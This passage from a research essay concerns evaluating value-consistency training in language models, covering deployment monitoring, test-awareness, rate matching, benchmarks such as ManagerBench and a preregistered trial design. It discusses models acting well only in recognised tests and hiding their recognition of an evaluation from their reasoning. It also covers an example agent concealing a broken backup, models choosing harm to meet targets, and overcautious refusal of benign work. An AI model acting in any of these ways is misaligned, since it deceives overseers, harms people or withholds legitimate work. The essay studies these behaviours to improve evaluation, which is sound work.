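Monitoring real use avoids the need to imitate deployment. Anthropic had an earlier model check about 10 percent of the actions that early versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 took while staff used them in Claude Code. The tasks were mostly ordinary engineering, and the check found no increase in concerning behaviour over previous models.

This is useful evidence about ordinary work, but it may contain few conflicts like the broken backup. If one such conflict occurred in every 10,000 tasks, a million tasks would contain about 100, and a monitor that examined a random 10 percent of the tasks would see about ten. It could also miss violations in those ten, because a status update that omits the failure looks harmless to a monitor that hasn't read the logs.

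Monitoring deployed models usually doesn't provide a fair comparison. Users may give a new model different tasks than they gave its predecessor, so a lower violation rate might not be due to training. Randomly assigning tasks to the two models would help, but some users would then depend on a model that the developer suspects has hidden risks. Monitoring is therefore better used to check results from matched tasks than to replace them.

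Anthropic also took some reassurance from how consistently Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved across variations of simulated conversations. But all those conversations were tests, so this consistency may not extend to real use. Anthropic adds that greater coherence could help a model pursue a harmful goal subtly across many conversations.

### Training models to ignore signs of a test

Disguising tests is likely to become harder as models improve at recognizing them. Developers could instead apply consistency training to the cues that distinguish tests from deployment, by giving the model test-like and deployment-like versions of a task and training it to act the same way in both. If this worked, test results would remain informative even when the model knew it was being tested.

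Elstner, who researches scheming at Apollo Research, objects to using ordinary cue-invariance training for this. To reproduce its answer to the clean prompt, the model would have to reason as if it had not seen any hint that it is being evaluated. It might learn to keep that recognition out of its written reasoning while still acting on it, and the developer would lose a useful warning sign without removing the fault.

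The objection applies less clearly to sycophancy, where the user's guess shouldn't affect the answer, whereas a hint about an evaluation is true information about the model's situation. Elstner accepts that the two cases aren't entirely distinct, because in both the developer wants the model to ignore the cue. But a general habit of keeping information out of its reasoning could be dangerous in other situations too.

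Elstner also worries that the training may have nothing to correct. If the model suspects a test in both versions of every training task, it will already behave the same way in both, but it might behave differently on a held-out task that looks more like real use. The paired versions therefore have to produce measurably different behaviour before training begins.

As a possible solution, Elstner suggests rewarding only the final action. Rate matching, a method he helped develop, takes this approach. The developer samples many replies to each version of a task and counts how often a chosen behaviour occurs. Reinforcement learning then moves the rate in one version towards a reference rate, with rewards and penalties that increase with the gap. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model mentions the cue.

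The effect of rate matching depends on which rate the developer uses as the reference. After training in the invented example, the agent hid the backup failure in 5 percent of test-like tasks and 20 percent of deployment-like ones. If the developer used the deployment rate as the reference, rate matching would teach the agent to hide the failure more often in tests, until it did so 20 percent of the time. This would not make the model safer, but a separate copy trained this way could be useful for estimating the real violation rate. If the developer used the lower rate as the reference, training would push violations in the deployment-like tasks down towards 5 percent.

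Rate matching has so far been tested on misleading hints in multiple-choice questions, not on signs that a model is being tested. Two small open models were trained to resist one kind of hint and then tested on five others. Rate matching reduced the influence of the new hints at least as well as training on stored answers. Unlike that method, it didn't significantly reduce how often the models mentioned the new hints when they followed them. It took about four times as much computation as training on stored answers. Rewarding only outcomes can still change a model's reasoning indirectly.

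Rate matching could also help with value-consistency training more broadly, because it doesn't need a clean prompt. The developer could match disclosure rates in medicine and finance directly. But equal rates wouldn't guarantee the same values, because a model might disclose 80 percent of the risks in each domain while omitting the most serious ones in finance.

A model could also learn to be consistent only in tasks that resemble the consistency training, and it would then do well on both the training pairs and similar test pairs. To check for this, the developer should keep some kinds of cues out of training. For example, the training pairs could vary explicit statements about an assessment, while the final comparison uses tidy folders and replayed jobs as cues, without any such statement.

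## Outcome measures that separate a learned value from learned answers to probes

Agreement between answers, the obvious measure of whether value-consistency training worked, can be high even when the answers have little substance. In the running example, a model would get a near-perfect score if it ended every reply by recommending a professional, refused every request, or warned about everything.

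De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that a model's consistency and its moral judgment don't always change together. They trained a small Gemma 4 model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding arguments that the model itself preferred in pairwise comparisons. The training rewarded argument quality rather than value consistency, but they also measured whether the model's verdicts stayed the same when the order of the options changed. The table gives results, in percent, on tests that the training didn't include.

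| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Model identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The model became more decisive, but its judgments did not improve. It also used "must" and "should" much more often, and "because" and "though" less. Putting four randomly chosen example answers in the prompt lowered the rate of changed verdicts to 4.3 percent without training, so this kind of consistency is easy to produce. The trained model's consistency did not carry over to the related task of comparing pairs of arguments, where its preference depended on their order in 38.5 percent of cases, up from about 30 percent.

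### Tasks that never name the value

One alternative is to observe what a model does in a task that never mentions the value. The software agent's task already qualifies, since its instructions don't mention honesty or risk. Under value generalization, the agent should report the broken backup more often after training, while under probe-matching its reporting should change little.

*Value Leakage* (2026) counts attempts instead of recording a yes-or-no outcome. Models worked on an agentic task that led to a donation, and the number of times they tried to send the donation depended on who would receive it. The averages come from 50 runs per condition, excluding refusals. A limit of 300 turns cut short 106 of 850 runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly for the recipients with whom the model was most persistent, so the true averages for those recipients are higher.

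The developer could similarly count how often the agent retries after a failed first attempt to report the backup. Some models persist at everything, so the developer needs to compare this count with the count for a trivial problem in the same task.

### Whether stated values predict actions

Recent studies give little reason to trust a model's answers about its own values, though asking for them would take less work than building agent tasks. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares models' stated values with the dialogue they write in 4,941 scenarios from five domains, and finds a persistent mismatch even when models reason explicitly first. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models' answers to dedicated questions suggested more concern for others and the environment than their choices in three social dilemmas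 did. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from a model's choices describe its later actions substantially better than the preferences it states.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences motivate a model's work. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and fitted a ranking for each model. The rankings predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, using 8,400 pairs of prompts. In one prompt of each pair, the model was told that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it ranked high. In the other, the sponsor would fund an outcome it ranked low.

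Three judge models compared the two entries without seeing the promises and preferred the one written for the favoured outcome 51.2 percent of the time (95 percent interval 48.7 to 53.6). The models that wrote the entries could do better, since an explicit appeal for effort raised the win rate to 76.8 percent and helped in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. Entries written for harmful causes won 40.5 percent of the time against entries written with no cause in the prompt, so the models didn't simply ignore the text about the sponsor.

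The donation experiment, whose result seems to conflict with this one, measured something different. In the donation task, the model's action directly benefited the recipient, whereas in the competition the outcome was a prize for unrelated work. Zhou and Ackerman report that *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split, in which preferences matched donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. This gives the developer more reason to measure whether the agent discloses the failure than how hard it works for an honest client.

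### Choices with a cost

In the training probes, the only downside of candour is that it disappoints the user. In a harder test, disclosure would also keep the model from something it has learned to pursue, such as finishing its task. For example, the developer could arrange the migration so that reporting the backup halts the job and makes the agent miss Friday's deadline.

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,440 scenarios built around such conflicts. In each, a model manages a farm, a bank or another organization and has a target to meet. In 1,428 scenarios, one option meets the target but harms people, and the other avoids the harm but performs worse. In the remaining 1,012, the option that meets the target damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so giving up the target is a mistake. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which some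 of the tested models made the right choice.

| Model | Avoids harming people | Meets the target when only objects suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.9 | 98.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.1 | 97.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87.5 | 44.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9 | 12.9 |

When asked directly, the models judged harm much as people did, so their harmful choices came from their priorities, not a failure to recognize harm. Some models scored more than ten points lower on harm avoidance when the prompt stressed the target. These scenarios spell out both options and their consequences, which makes them easier than an agent task where the model has to notice the problem itself. They also force a choice and count refusals as errors, and Mahajan and colleagues showed how much such rules can affect the results.

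A drawback described in a prompt may not affect what a model does. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, models wrote no better when offered a prize they supposedly preferred. Simhi and colleagues found that raising the operational benefit from 10 to 50 percent hardly affected GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, though it made several other models choose harm more often. The developer should therefore check that a longer delay makes the untrained agent less likely to report the failure. If it doesn't, the trained agent's acceptance of a delay is not evidence of how it ranks candour.

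If the value has generalized, the trained agent should accept larger delays than the untrained one to report a serious failure. If the agent has only learned answers to the probes, the delays it accepts should change little, since none of the probes required a choice between giving a warning and completing the task.

### Benign items

A test needs cases in which the cautious answer is wrong, as Claude Sonnet 4's scores show. Judged only on the human-harm scenarios, the model would have looked almost ideal. But in 87 percent of the scenarios where only objects would be harmed, it gave up the target or gave no usable answer. Simhi and colleagues combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either score is low, and Claude Sonnet 4 gets 22.7 out of 100.

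The developer's benign items could include a homeowner who mentions a scratched floorboard, and a migration whose backup works but has last year's date in its filename. The developer should score a needless warning on these items as a failure, which Han and colleagues did not do for the harmless prompts they used with SAGE-Eval. A warning about the floorboard would suggest that the model has learned to add warnings to cheerful messages, rather than to put candour about serious risks above comfort.

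### Items in which one fact changes

Benign items catch a model that warns about everything, but they may differ from the dangerous ones in many ways. A sensitivity item changes one morally relevant fact and leaves the rest of the wording alone. In one version of the building scenario, the ceiling sags where a supporting wall stood. In the other, the old wall held up nothing and the sag is a loose strip of wallpaper. The measure is

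sensitivity = P(warning | serious risk) − P(warning | trivial risk)

Suppose the untrained model discloses 40 percent of serious risks and 10 percent of trivial ones, so its sensitivity is 30 points. After training, Model A discloses 65 percent of serious risks and 12 percent of trivial ones, while Model B discloses 65 percent and 35 percent. Both models disclose serious risks more often, by 25 points, but only Model A's sensitivity has increased, to 53 points, which means it has become better at telling serious risks from trivial ones. Model B's sensitivity is still 30 points, which is what we would expect from probe-matching if the serious and trivial versions resemble the probes equally.

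ManagerBench includes a simple test of this kind. Its scenarios put either 5 or 15 percent of people at risk, and every model avoided harm more often when the percentage was higher. This result is reassuring, but a larger number is easy to notice. The developer learns more by changing a fact whose importance depends on understanding the situation, such as whether the wall supported the ceiling.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a harder test, MORABLES, which pairs 709 classical fables with counterfactual rewrites, so remembering the familiar story shouldn't be enough. After training, accuracy fell by 3.1 points (95 percent interval 1.5 to 4.8), though the order of the options affected answers less. Training that makes a model ignore irrelevant changes can evidently leave it no better at using relevant ones, and perhaps worse.

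Some facts should make a warning shorter or unnecessary. If the homeowner adds that an engineer has already propped up the ceiling, a good reply might only say to keep the props in place. A model that still gives its full warning has learned the answer to an earlier version of the question.

### Conflict items

In the developer's training data, every serious risk appeared in a cheerful message, so the model could have learned to respond to the risk or to the cheerfulness. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that training doesn't settle which, because parameter updates don't separate the feature that makes a task learnable from one that merely accompanies it. After training, evaluators can use conflict items to test which feature the model responds to.

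*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) used this design with examples in the prompt. A model sees a user repeatedly choose AI agents that combine one value with one superficial trait, such as formal agents that avoid harm over informal ones that favour justice. The model then predicts whether the user would choose an informal agent that avoids harm or a formal one that favours justice.

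Across nine models and 104,725 answers, the prediction followed the value only 30 percent of the time, and every model scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Increasing the number of examples to 40 made almost no difference. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average to 33 percent, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent.

Participants who knew the user's preferred value predicted the intended choice in 91 percent of 200 trials, and in a second study they matched agents to their traits in 98 percent of 210 trials. But the researchers had told them the value, so these figures don't show that people would infer it from the examples. Models also did well when told the values, but they seem to have difficulty inferring them from examples, which they must do in value-consistency training.

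The score of 30 percent shows that models can strongly favour a superficial feature like formality over a value like justice when the examples fit both. It does not predict how the developer's model would score, because the experiment did not change any model's parameters and asked for predictions about a user, who might really care more about formality than justice.

The developer needs two kinds of conflict item, in which the surface features and the actual risk point to different answers. In the first, a cheerful homeowner asks about paint and mentions a squeaky door, which doesn't need a warning despite how the message reads. In the second, a dry inspection form records a cracked beam between two gutter measurements, and the beam does need one. A model that always warns fails the first kind, and a model that never warns fails the second. If the value has generalized, the trained model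 should do well on both. If the model has only learned to match the probes, it should warn about the door and not mention the beam.

### Fixing the right answer

All these measures except the simplest agreement score need a correct answer, and people disagree about values. Some would spare a dying patient bad news that others would insist on giving. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) dealt with disagreement before testing any model. Five annotators, who didn't know the purpose of the study, rated 242 pairs of phrases. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four annotators chose the intended phrase as better and at least four agreed on whether the difference was moral. These criteria and a further limit on the moral ratings left 227 pairs.

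The second condition matters because, if the five annotators had chosen between the two phrases by tossing coins, at least four would still have picked the intended one 19 percent of the time (6 of the 32 possible results).

People can agree that one option is worse without thinking it is very bad. In ManagerBench, 25 annotators compared the options on a scale where 1 meant that the option meant to be harmful was much more harmful and 4 was neutral. The human-harm scenarios averaged 2.9, and Simhi and colleagues excluded domains and kinds of harm with averages above 3.0 from their main test. Even with these exclusions, some readers would think that a small harm was worth a large operational gain.

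The developer can reduce disagreement by asking annotators whether knowing about the sagging ceiling would change what they did next, a narrower question than whether the assistant should mention it. This is how the developer defines a material risk, and people who disagree about tact can still agree on the answer. Scenarios without agreement can go into a separate set that measures only whether the model answers consistently. Excluding them from the main set limits its results to clear cases.

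### Checking the judge

When a language model decides whether a reply contains a warning, its mistakes can create a gain. If the true disclosure rate is p, the judge recognizes a share s of real disclosures, and it wrongly credits a share f of the other replies, then

observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose 40 percent of replies contain a real disclosure (p), the judge detects 90 percent of those (s), and it wrongly counts 10 percent of the other replies as disclosures (f). The observed rate is 42 percent. Training then teaches the model to write vague phrases that sound like warnings, which raises f to 30 percent and leaves p and s unchanged. The observed rate rises to 54 percent, a gain of 12 points with no additional disclosure. A single estimate of the judge's accuracy would miss this, so people should grade random samples of replies from before and after training without knowing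 which is which.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings of 15,000 pairs of arguments. When the judge preferred the same argument in both orders, it agreed with people 93.3 percent of the time on pairs where human preference was strongest and 55.0 percent on pairs where human ratings were nearly tied. The developer's sample should therefore include plenty of borderline warnings.

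They also had a larger model, which took no part in training, rescore the same replies. Its scores also showed that advice had become less indirect, but by 10.6 points instead of the 19.3 points found when the trained model scored itself. Changing the judge may therefore alter the size of an effect without changing its direction. Zhou and Ackerman's appeal for effort is a useful check on null results because it showed that their judges could detect better work.

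### Comparing and patching activations

Behavioural measures can't cover every case, so researchers also look for a change inside the model that explains its behaviour. Gautam and colleagues did this for sycophancy. They took Gemma-3-4B-Instruct and four copies with different kinds of cue-invariance training, and gave them 300 exam questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. At a chosen layer, the direction of change is

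Δ = average of (activation in the trained copy − activation in the original model)

measured at the last token before the answer. Three of the copies had learned to match internal states, each at a different place in the network. Their directions were similar, with an average cosine of about 0.75 at the output of the attention mechanism in layer 13 and 0.79 at the output of the feed-forward block, where 1 would mean identical directions.

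A fifth copy, fine-tuned on ordinary instructions with no consistency objective, didn't share this direction. The researchers also tested whether a simple linear formula could predict the change at the feed-forward output from the change at the attention output. It could for the three consistency methods, but for the fifth copy it explained only 20 percent of the variation. The common pattern is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of fine-tuning in general.

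To test for a causal effect, they used patching, which copies an activation from one model's run into another's. They selected prompts on which the original model gave the user's wrong answer and the trained model answered correctly. Copying a single activation at layer 26 from the trained model into the original recovered 78 percent of the difference in accuracy between the two models.

This shows that the activation is enough to change most of these answers, but it may not reveal how the trained model resists the user. At a late layer, just before the answer, the activation may already encode the chosen letter, so copying it would copy the answer. Patches at early layers recovered little, which fits this reading. A better test would copy the activation from a question with a different correct letter. The patch carried an answer if the patched model gives that other letter, and some resistance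 to the hint if the model answers its own question correctly.

The copy with output-level training changed in a different direction, which Gautam and colleagues interpret as a distinct way of correcting the fault. But output-level training barely reduced sycophancy in this model. The biased reasoning rate went from 43.6 to 41.8 percent on one test and from 52.0 to 52.4 percent on another. The three methods that match internal states lowered it to between 0.9 and 10.4 percent on the first test and between 0.1 and 3.9 percent on the second. The direction may differ only because output-level training didn't work and the other methods did.

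The analysis concerns sycophancy prompts, not values. Each question has one correct answer, so the model never has to decide whether candour matters more than comfort, and all 300 prompts use the same kind of cue. Gautam and colleagues also say they haven't established a complete causal mechanism or shown that the pattern holds for other faults and model families.

### Why a shared representation proves little

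Similar activations during disclosure in medicine and in building repair would not prove that a single value is at work in both domains, because untrained models already use the same components for very different judgments. In each of 14 open models, Liga and colleagues identified ten attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier words) that affected moral answers. They then tested these heads on pairs of phrases about morality, prudence, manners, taste and evidence.

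The heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on the others. The ratio was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally", with a 97.5 percent interval from 0.92 to 1.07, and 0.90 without the word. On a separate set of ethical scenarios, removing the heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable actions by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for ten random heads. The models depend on these heads for moral judgments, but also use them to judge rude remarks. Many of the more specific features that seemed moral mostly responded to the word "morally".

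*Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some models' ratings of how moral a sentence is correlate with their ratings of how grammatical it is. A component that helps with both a drug interaction and a sagging ceiling might therefore track only whether something is bad.

A model can also represent information that its choices don't reflect. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo and Pan (2026) could read the relative values of possible actions from an agent's activations even when the agent preferred a worse action. "Value" here means expected future reward, not a moral value, but the same gap could exist for risks. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a similar result in simple grid worlds, where editing activations during the agent's reasoning gave only limited control over its actions. Closer activations don't guarantee better judgments either. Plain fine-tuning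 brought activations closer together in one of the models Wu and colleagues trained but made that model worse at recognizing violations.

### Testing one direction in trained and held-out domains

A stronger test is whether the change that training made in medicine, finance and law also causes disclosure in other domains. The developer would run the consistency-trained model and the self-training control on scenarios from those three domains and average the difference in their activations. This average gives a direction, which the developer would remove from the trained model's activations while it works on building repair, counting how often it discloses.

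For example, training raised disclosure in building repair from 40 to 65 percent. If removing the direction lowers it to 45 percent, the direction accounts for up to 20 of the 25 points. If removing random directions of the same size lowers disclosure by 5 points, that estimate falls to about 15. The developer would then repeat the test on the agent task. Even if removing the direction doesn't lower disclosure, the model might have learned the value in a form that a single direction doesn't capture.

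Even a clear success could mean that the direction makes the model write more warnings in general. To check, the developer can add the direction to the untrained model and see how it responds to the sensitivity items. If warnings about loose wallpaper increase as much as warnings about a failing ceiling, the direction represents a general habit of warning.

Liga and colleagues found several ways such tests can mislead. Nearly every head had a larger effect on moral prompts, so raw effects made individual heads look more specialized than they were. Comparing each head's share of the total effect removed this problem. Using control prompts with a different sentence frame also exaggerated specialization, as did testing components on the same pairs used to select them. The developer should therefore choose the direction on one set of scenarios, test it on another, and include ordinary requests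 with the same layout.

Each prediction in the table below compares the trained model with the untrained one in held-out domains. The predictions assume that the model can recognize the risk and that every training probe contained a serious risk. The last column requires matched test-like and deployment-like versions of each item.

| Measure | Value generalization | Probe-matching | Side effect of any fine-tuning | Good behaviour only in recognized tests |
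|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value never named | More disclosure | Little or no gain | Any gain also appears in the self-training control | Gain only in the test-like version |
| Disclosure has a cost | More disclosure, even at some cost to the task | Little or no gain | Any gain also appears in the control | Accepts the cost only in the test-like version |
| Surface and risk conflict | Warnings follow the risk | Warnings follow the surface | Warnings change on both kinds of item, as in the control | Warnings follow the risk only in the test-like version |
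| One relevant fact changes | Larger difference between serious and trivial risks | Warnings rise for both if both resemble a probe | Warnings rise for both, as in the control | Larger difference only in the test-like version |
| Benign requests | No extra warnings | Extra warnings where the wording resembles a probe | Extra warnings, as in the control | No extra warnings in either version |
| Removal of the direction learned in training domains | Disclosure falls in training and held-out domains | Disclosure falls mainly where the wording resembles a probe | No larger fall than with random directions | Disclosure falls mainly in the test-like version |

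## A worked trial: comparison arms, sample size and decision rule

The developer can combine these controls in one trial to test whether rewarding agreement across domains makes a model disclose serious risks in new domains more often than rewarding each disclosure separately does. The design below is a proposal, and its results are invented.

### Domains and arms

The trial uses advice requests in eight domains: medicine, finance, law, building repair, car repair, cooking, travel and employment. For each domain, one team writes training prompts, and another writes a test set without seeing them. Each test set has 200 requests that contain a serious risk and 100 that contain a trivial risk or none. The developer trains on seven domains, tests on the held-out eighth, and repeats this until each domain has been held out once, which makes eight rounds, or folds.

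The developer uses two more domains, gardening and pet care, only in a pilot to choose the learning rate and other settings, which are then frozen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a similar rotation to choose settings, but this trial uses rotation only to measure transfer.

The sealed domain is the software agent's work. After the rotation, the developer trains on all eight domains and submits every version of the model together for a single test on 100 agent tasks.

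The trial compares five versions, or arms.

| Arm | Training | Explanation that a gain over this arm rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | None | The model already disclosed risks this often |
| Self-training control | The model's own ordinary replies to the training prompts | Any fine-tuning would have had this effect |
| Ordinary value training | A judge rewards each good answer separately | Rewarding single answers was enough |
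| Random pairing | The same reward, plus a bonus when replies to two randomly chosen prompts agree | Any pressure to agree would have worked |
| Full objective | The same reward, plus a bonus when replies to prompts that pose the same conflict in different domains agree | (This is the arm under test) |

The trial mainly compares the full objective with ordinary value training. Both arms need the same prompts, judge, number of sampled replies and number of training steps, and the developer should try the same number of settings for each in the pilot. The bonus will have little effect if ordinary training already produces disclosure on 98 percent of risky training prompts, because nearly every pair will agree and the two arms will receive almost the same reward. The developer can check for this in the pilot and, if so, weaken the ordinary reward in both arms.

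The random-pairing arm is informative only if the training prompts include harmless requests. If every prompt contained a serious risk, random pairs would pose the same conflict as the chosen ones. If half the prompts are harmless, half of the random pairs combine a dangerous request with a harmless one, and the bonus rewards the model for treating them alike. That could make this arm worse than ordinary training, so beating it is weak evidence on its own.

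### Why domains are the main sample

The developer wants to learn about domains that nobody has tested, and the trial includes only eight domains. The eight test sets contain 1,600 prompts with a serious risk, but prompts within a domain share vocabulary and hazards and depend on the model's knowledge of the same subject, so their results tend to be similar.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) explains how to allow for this with the design effect, a measure from survey statistics of how much clustering inflates the variance of an average:

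design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of prompts per domain, and r is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between domains. With 200 prompts per domain and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. The 1,600 prompts carry as much information as about 77 independent prompts (1,600 / 20.9).

| Domains | Prompts per domain | Total prompts | Equivalent independent prompts if r = 0.1 |
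|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 68 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 77 |
| 8 | 400 | 3,200 | 78 |
| 16 | 100 | 1,600 | 147 |

Doubling the number of prompts in each domain adds almost no information, but spreading the original 1,600 prompts over twice as many domains nearly doubles it. With eight domains, the equivalent number of independent prompts can't exceed 80, however many prompts the developer writes.

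Accounting for clustering can greatly increase a benchmark's margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, tripled when the calculation accounted for shared passages. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with an average correlation of 0.896 between results under the same rule. The correction increases its margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points, so it can't distinguish three leading models that had seemed to differ.

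The developer needs the correlation for gains, which may differ from the correlation for raw scores. Some domains are harder for every arm, and subtracting one arm's score from another's on the same prompts removes much of that difference. Even a small correlation can matter. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared nine pairs of models ranked next to each other on 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects. Four pairs were too close to tell apart when the analysis treated questions as independent, and six were too close when it grouped them by subject. With about 860 questions per subject, a correlation of 0.01 would inflate the variance almost tenfold.

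### The smallest gain the trial can detect

The simplest analysis treats the eight domain averages as the data. For each domain, the developer subtracts the disclosure rate after ordinary value training from the rate under the full objective. If s is the standard deviation of these eight gains, a formula in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives the smallest true gain that the trial would detect 80 percent of the time:

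smallest detectable gain = (2.365 + 0.896) × s / √8

The two numbers in brackets come from the t distribution for eight observations. The more common normal distribution would make the confidence interval about a sixth too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that intervals based on the normal distribution were too narrow for small evaluations, even after an adjustment for clustering. They recommend Bayesian models, which can also represent the clusters directly.

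Suppose the two arms disclose 55 and 65 percent of risks and their replies to the same prompt correlate at 0.3. If r is also 0.1 for the gains, s is about 19 points, and the trial can reliably detect only gains of about 21 points or more. To detect a gain of 10 points with eight domains, s would have to be below about 8.7 points.

The developer should therefore look at the pilot before committing to eight domains. Two pilot domains give only a crude estimate of s, but they can reveal that s is far too large for eight domains to be enough. If s is 19 points, detecting a 10-point gain would take about 30 domains.

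### How to read eight wins

A sign test counts how many domains improved and ignores the size of each gain. If the full objective had no effect and the domains were independent, each domain would be equally likely to show a gain or a loss. The chance that all eight would go the same way is 2/256, so eight gains have a two-sided p-value of 0.008. Seven gains and one loss have a p-value of 18/256, or 0.07, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

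These p-values are too small because the eight folds aren't independent. Any two share six of their seven training domains. If the medical prompts suit the full objective unusually well, they can raise the gain in all seven folds that train on them. In the extreme case where all eight results rose and fell together, eight gains would be as likely by chance as one.

The same problem arises in cross-validation, which tests a model by rotating the part of the data left out. *Assessment of Multiple-Biomarker Classifiers* (2019) cites a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no method can give an unbiased estimate of the variance in every case. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) argues that overlap between training sets need not inflate the main part of the variance. That may not hold for eight domains as different as cooking and law, and even if it does, the folds are still not independent.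 The 2026 paper also notes that repeating cross-validation on fixed data measures only the variation due to splitting, so the developer would learn little about new domains by running the rotation again.

The developer could avoid the overlap by dividing the domains into four pairs, training on one domain in each pair and testing on the other. But even four wins out of four would give a p-value of 0.125, and with only one training domain, there would be no agreement across domains to reward. It makes more sense to keep the rotation, treat the sign test as supporting evidence, and require the result to hold in the sealed domain.

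### Training seeds

Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce different models, because a random seed determines details such as the order of the examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), models that differed only in their seed sometimes had substantially different harmfulness scores. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a report on training models to reason in Greek, found that seeds affected results more than any change to the data or recipe. It estimates that detecting a 6.3-point effect would take about 11 seeds per arm, and a 3.2-point effect about 40. With the usual 80 percent chance of detection, both figures imply a standard deviation between seeds of about 5 points.

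If seeds vary that much here, using two per arm in each fold would give a standard error of 5 points for the gain in a single domain. Averaging the gains over eight folds with different seeds would reduce the standard error to about 1.8 points. The sealed test has no other folds to average over, so it needs more seeds. With ten per arm, the standard error due to seed variation would be about 2.2 points.

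The four trained arms therefore need 64 runs for the rotation and 40 for the sealed test. The developer should average over seeds before comparing domains, since running more seeds does not increase the number of domains tested. Africa and Mani, for example, based a significance test on 175 reward-hacking runs that came from at most seven starting models. Runs that share a starting model tend to resemble each other, so the p-value probably overstates the evidence.

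### A decision rule fixed in advance

The developer should publish the decision rule before the main trial, along with the prompts, the judge, the model versions and the planned analysis. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) recommends this practice, called preregistration, for research on language technology. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls it "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

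For this trial, the result supports the claim only if all four conditions hold:

1. Across the eight left-out domains, the full objective raises disclosure by an average of at least 10 points over ordinary value training, and the 95 percent interval excludes zero.
2. It also beats self-training and random pairing, with intervals that exclude zero.
3. It beats ordinary value training on the deployment-like versions of the sealed agent tasks, again with an interval that excludes zero.
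4. Compared with ordinary value training, needless warnings rise by no more than 5 points and accuracy on a general exam falls by no more than 2 points. The whole interval must stay within each limit.

The 10-point threshold is the smallest gain that would justify the extra work of finding matched conflicts. Another developer could reasonably choose a different number, but must choose it before seeing the results. A threshold is necessary because a large trial can detect differences too small to matter. Gringras found that two ways of running models as agents lowered measured safety by 0.8 points. Both differences were statistically significant but fell within the preregistered 2-point margin for treating results as equivalent.

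Two results would count against the claim. If the interval for the average gain lies entirely below 10 points, the consistency objective adds too little in new subjects. If the interval for the sealed tasks lies entirely below 10 points, any gain in new subjects doesn't extend usefully to agent work, which is evidence against value generalization in the full sense. Before drawing the second conclusion, the developer should confirm that the agent recognizes the danger when asked directly.

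Any other result is inconclusive. For example, with a standard deviation of 19 points between domains, an average gain of 9 points would have an interval from about −7 to 25, which is compatible with both no effect and a very large one. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) set a similar rule in advance, with separate outcomes for a pass, a clean negative and an inconclusive trial. Defining the inconclusive outcome beforehand makes it harder to present a weak trial as a success or a refutation.

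The rule is strict enough that a true gain of exactly 10 points would miss the first condition about half the time, because chance is as likely to push the average below 10 as above it. If the standard deviation is 8 points, a true gain of 15 points would meet that condition about 96 percent of the time.

Limits on averages can also miss rare but serious harm, such as an agent revealing someone's medical history while disclosing a risk. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1 percent failure rate with 95 percent confidence takes 299 independent trials without a failure. An agent with that failure rate would pass all 100 sealed tasks 37 percent of the time.

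A preregistered plan can still be corrected. Gringras added a sycophancy benchmark in a public addendum after realizing that the original questions didn't measure a safety property. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked each plan with a hash, a code that reveals any later edit, and kept flawed plans as a record. The developer could do the same, and should also report the pilot, as *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends. If the developer needs to tune settings after registering the plan, the plan can specify the tuning procedure instead of the final values, as *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes.

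### Three invented results

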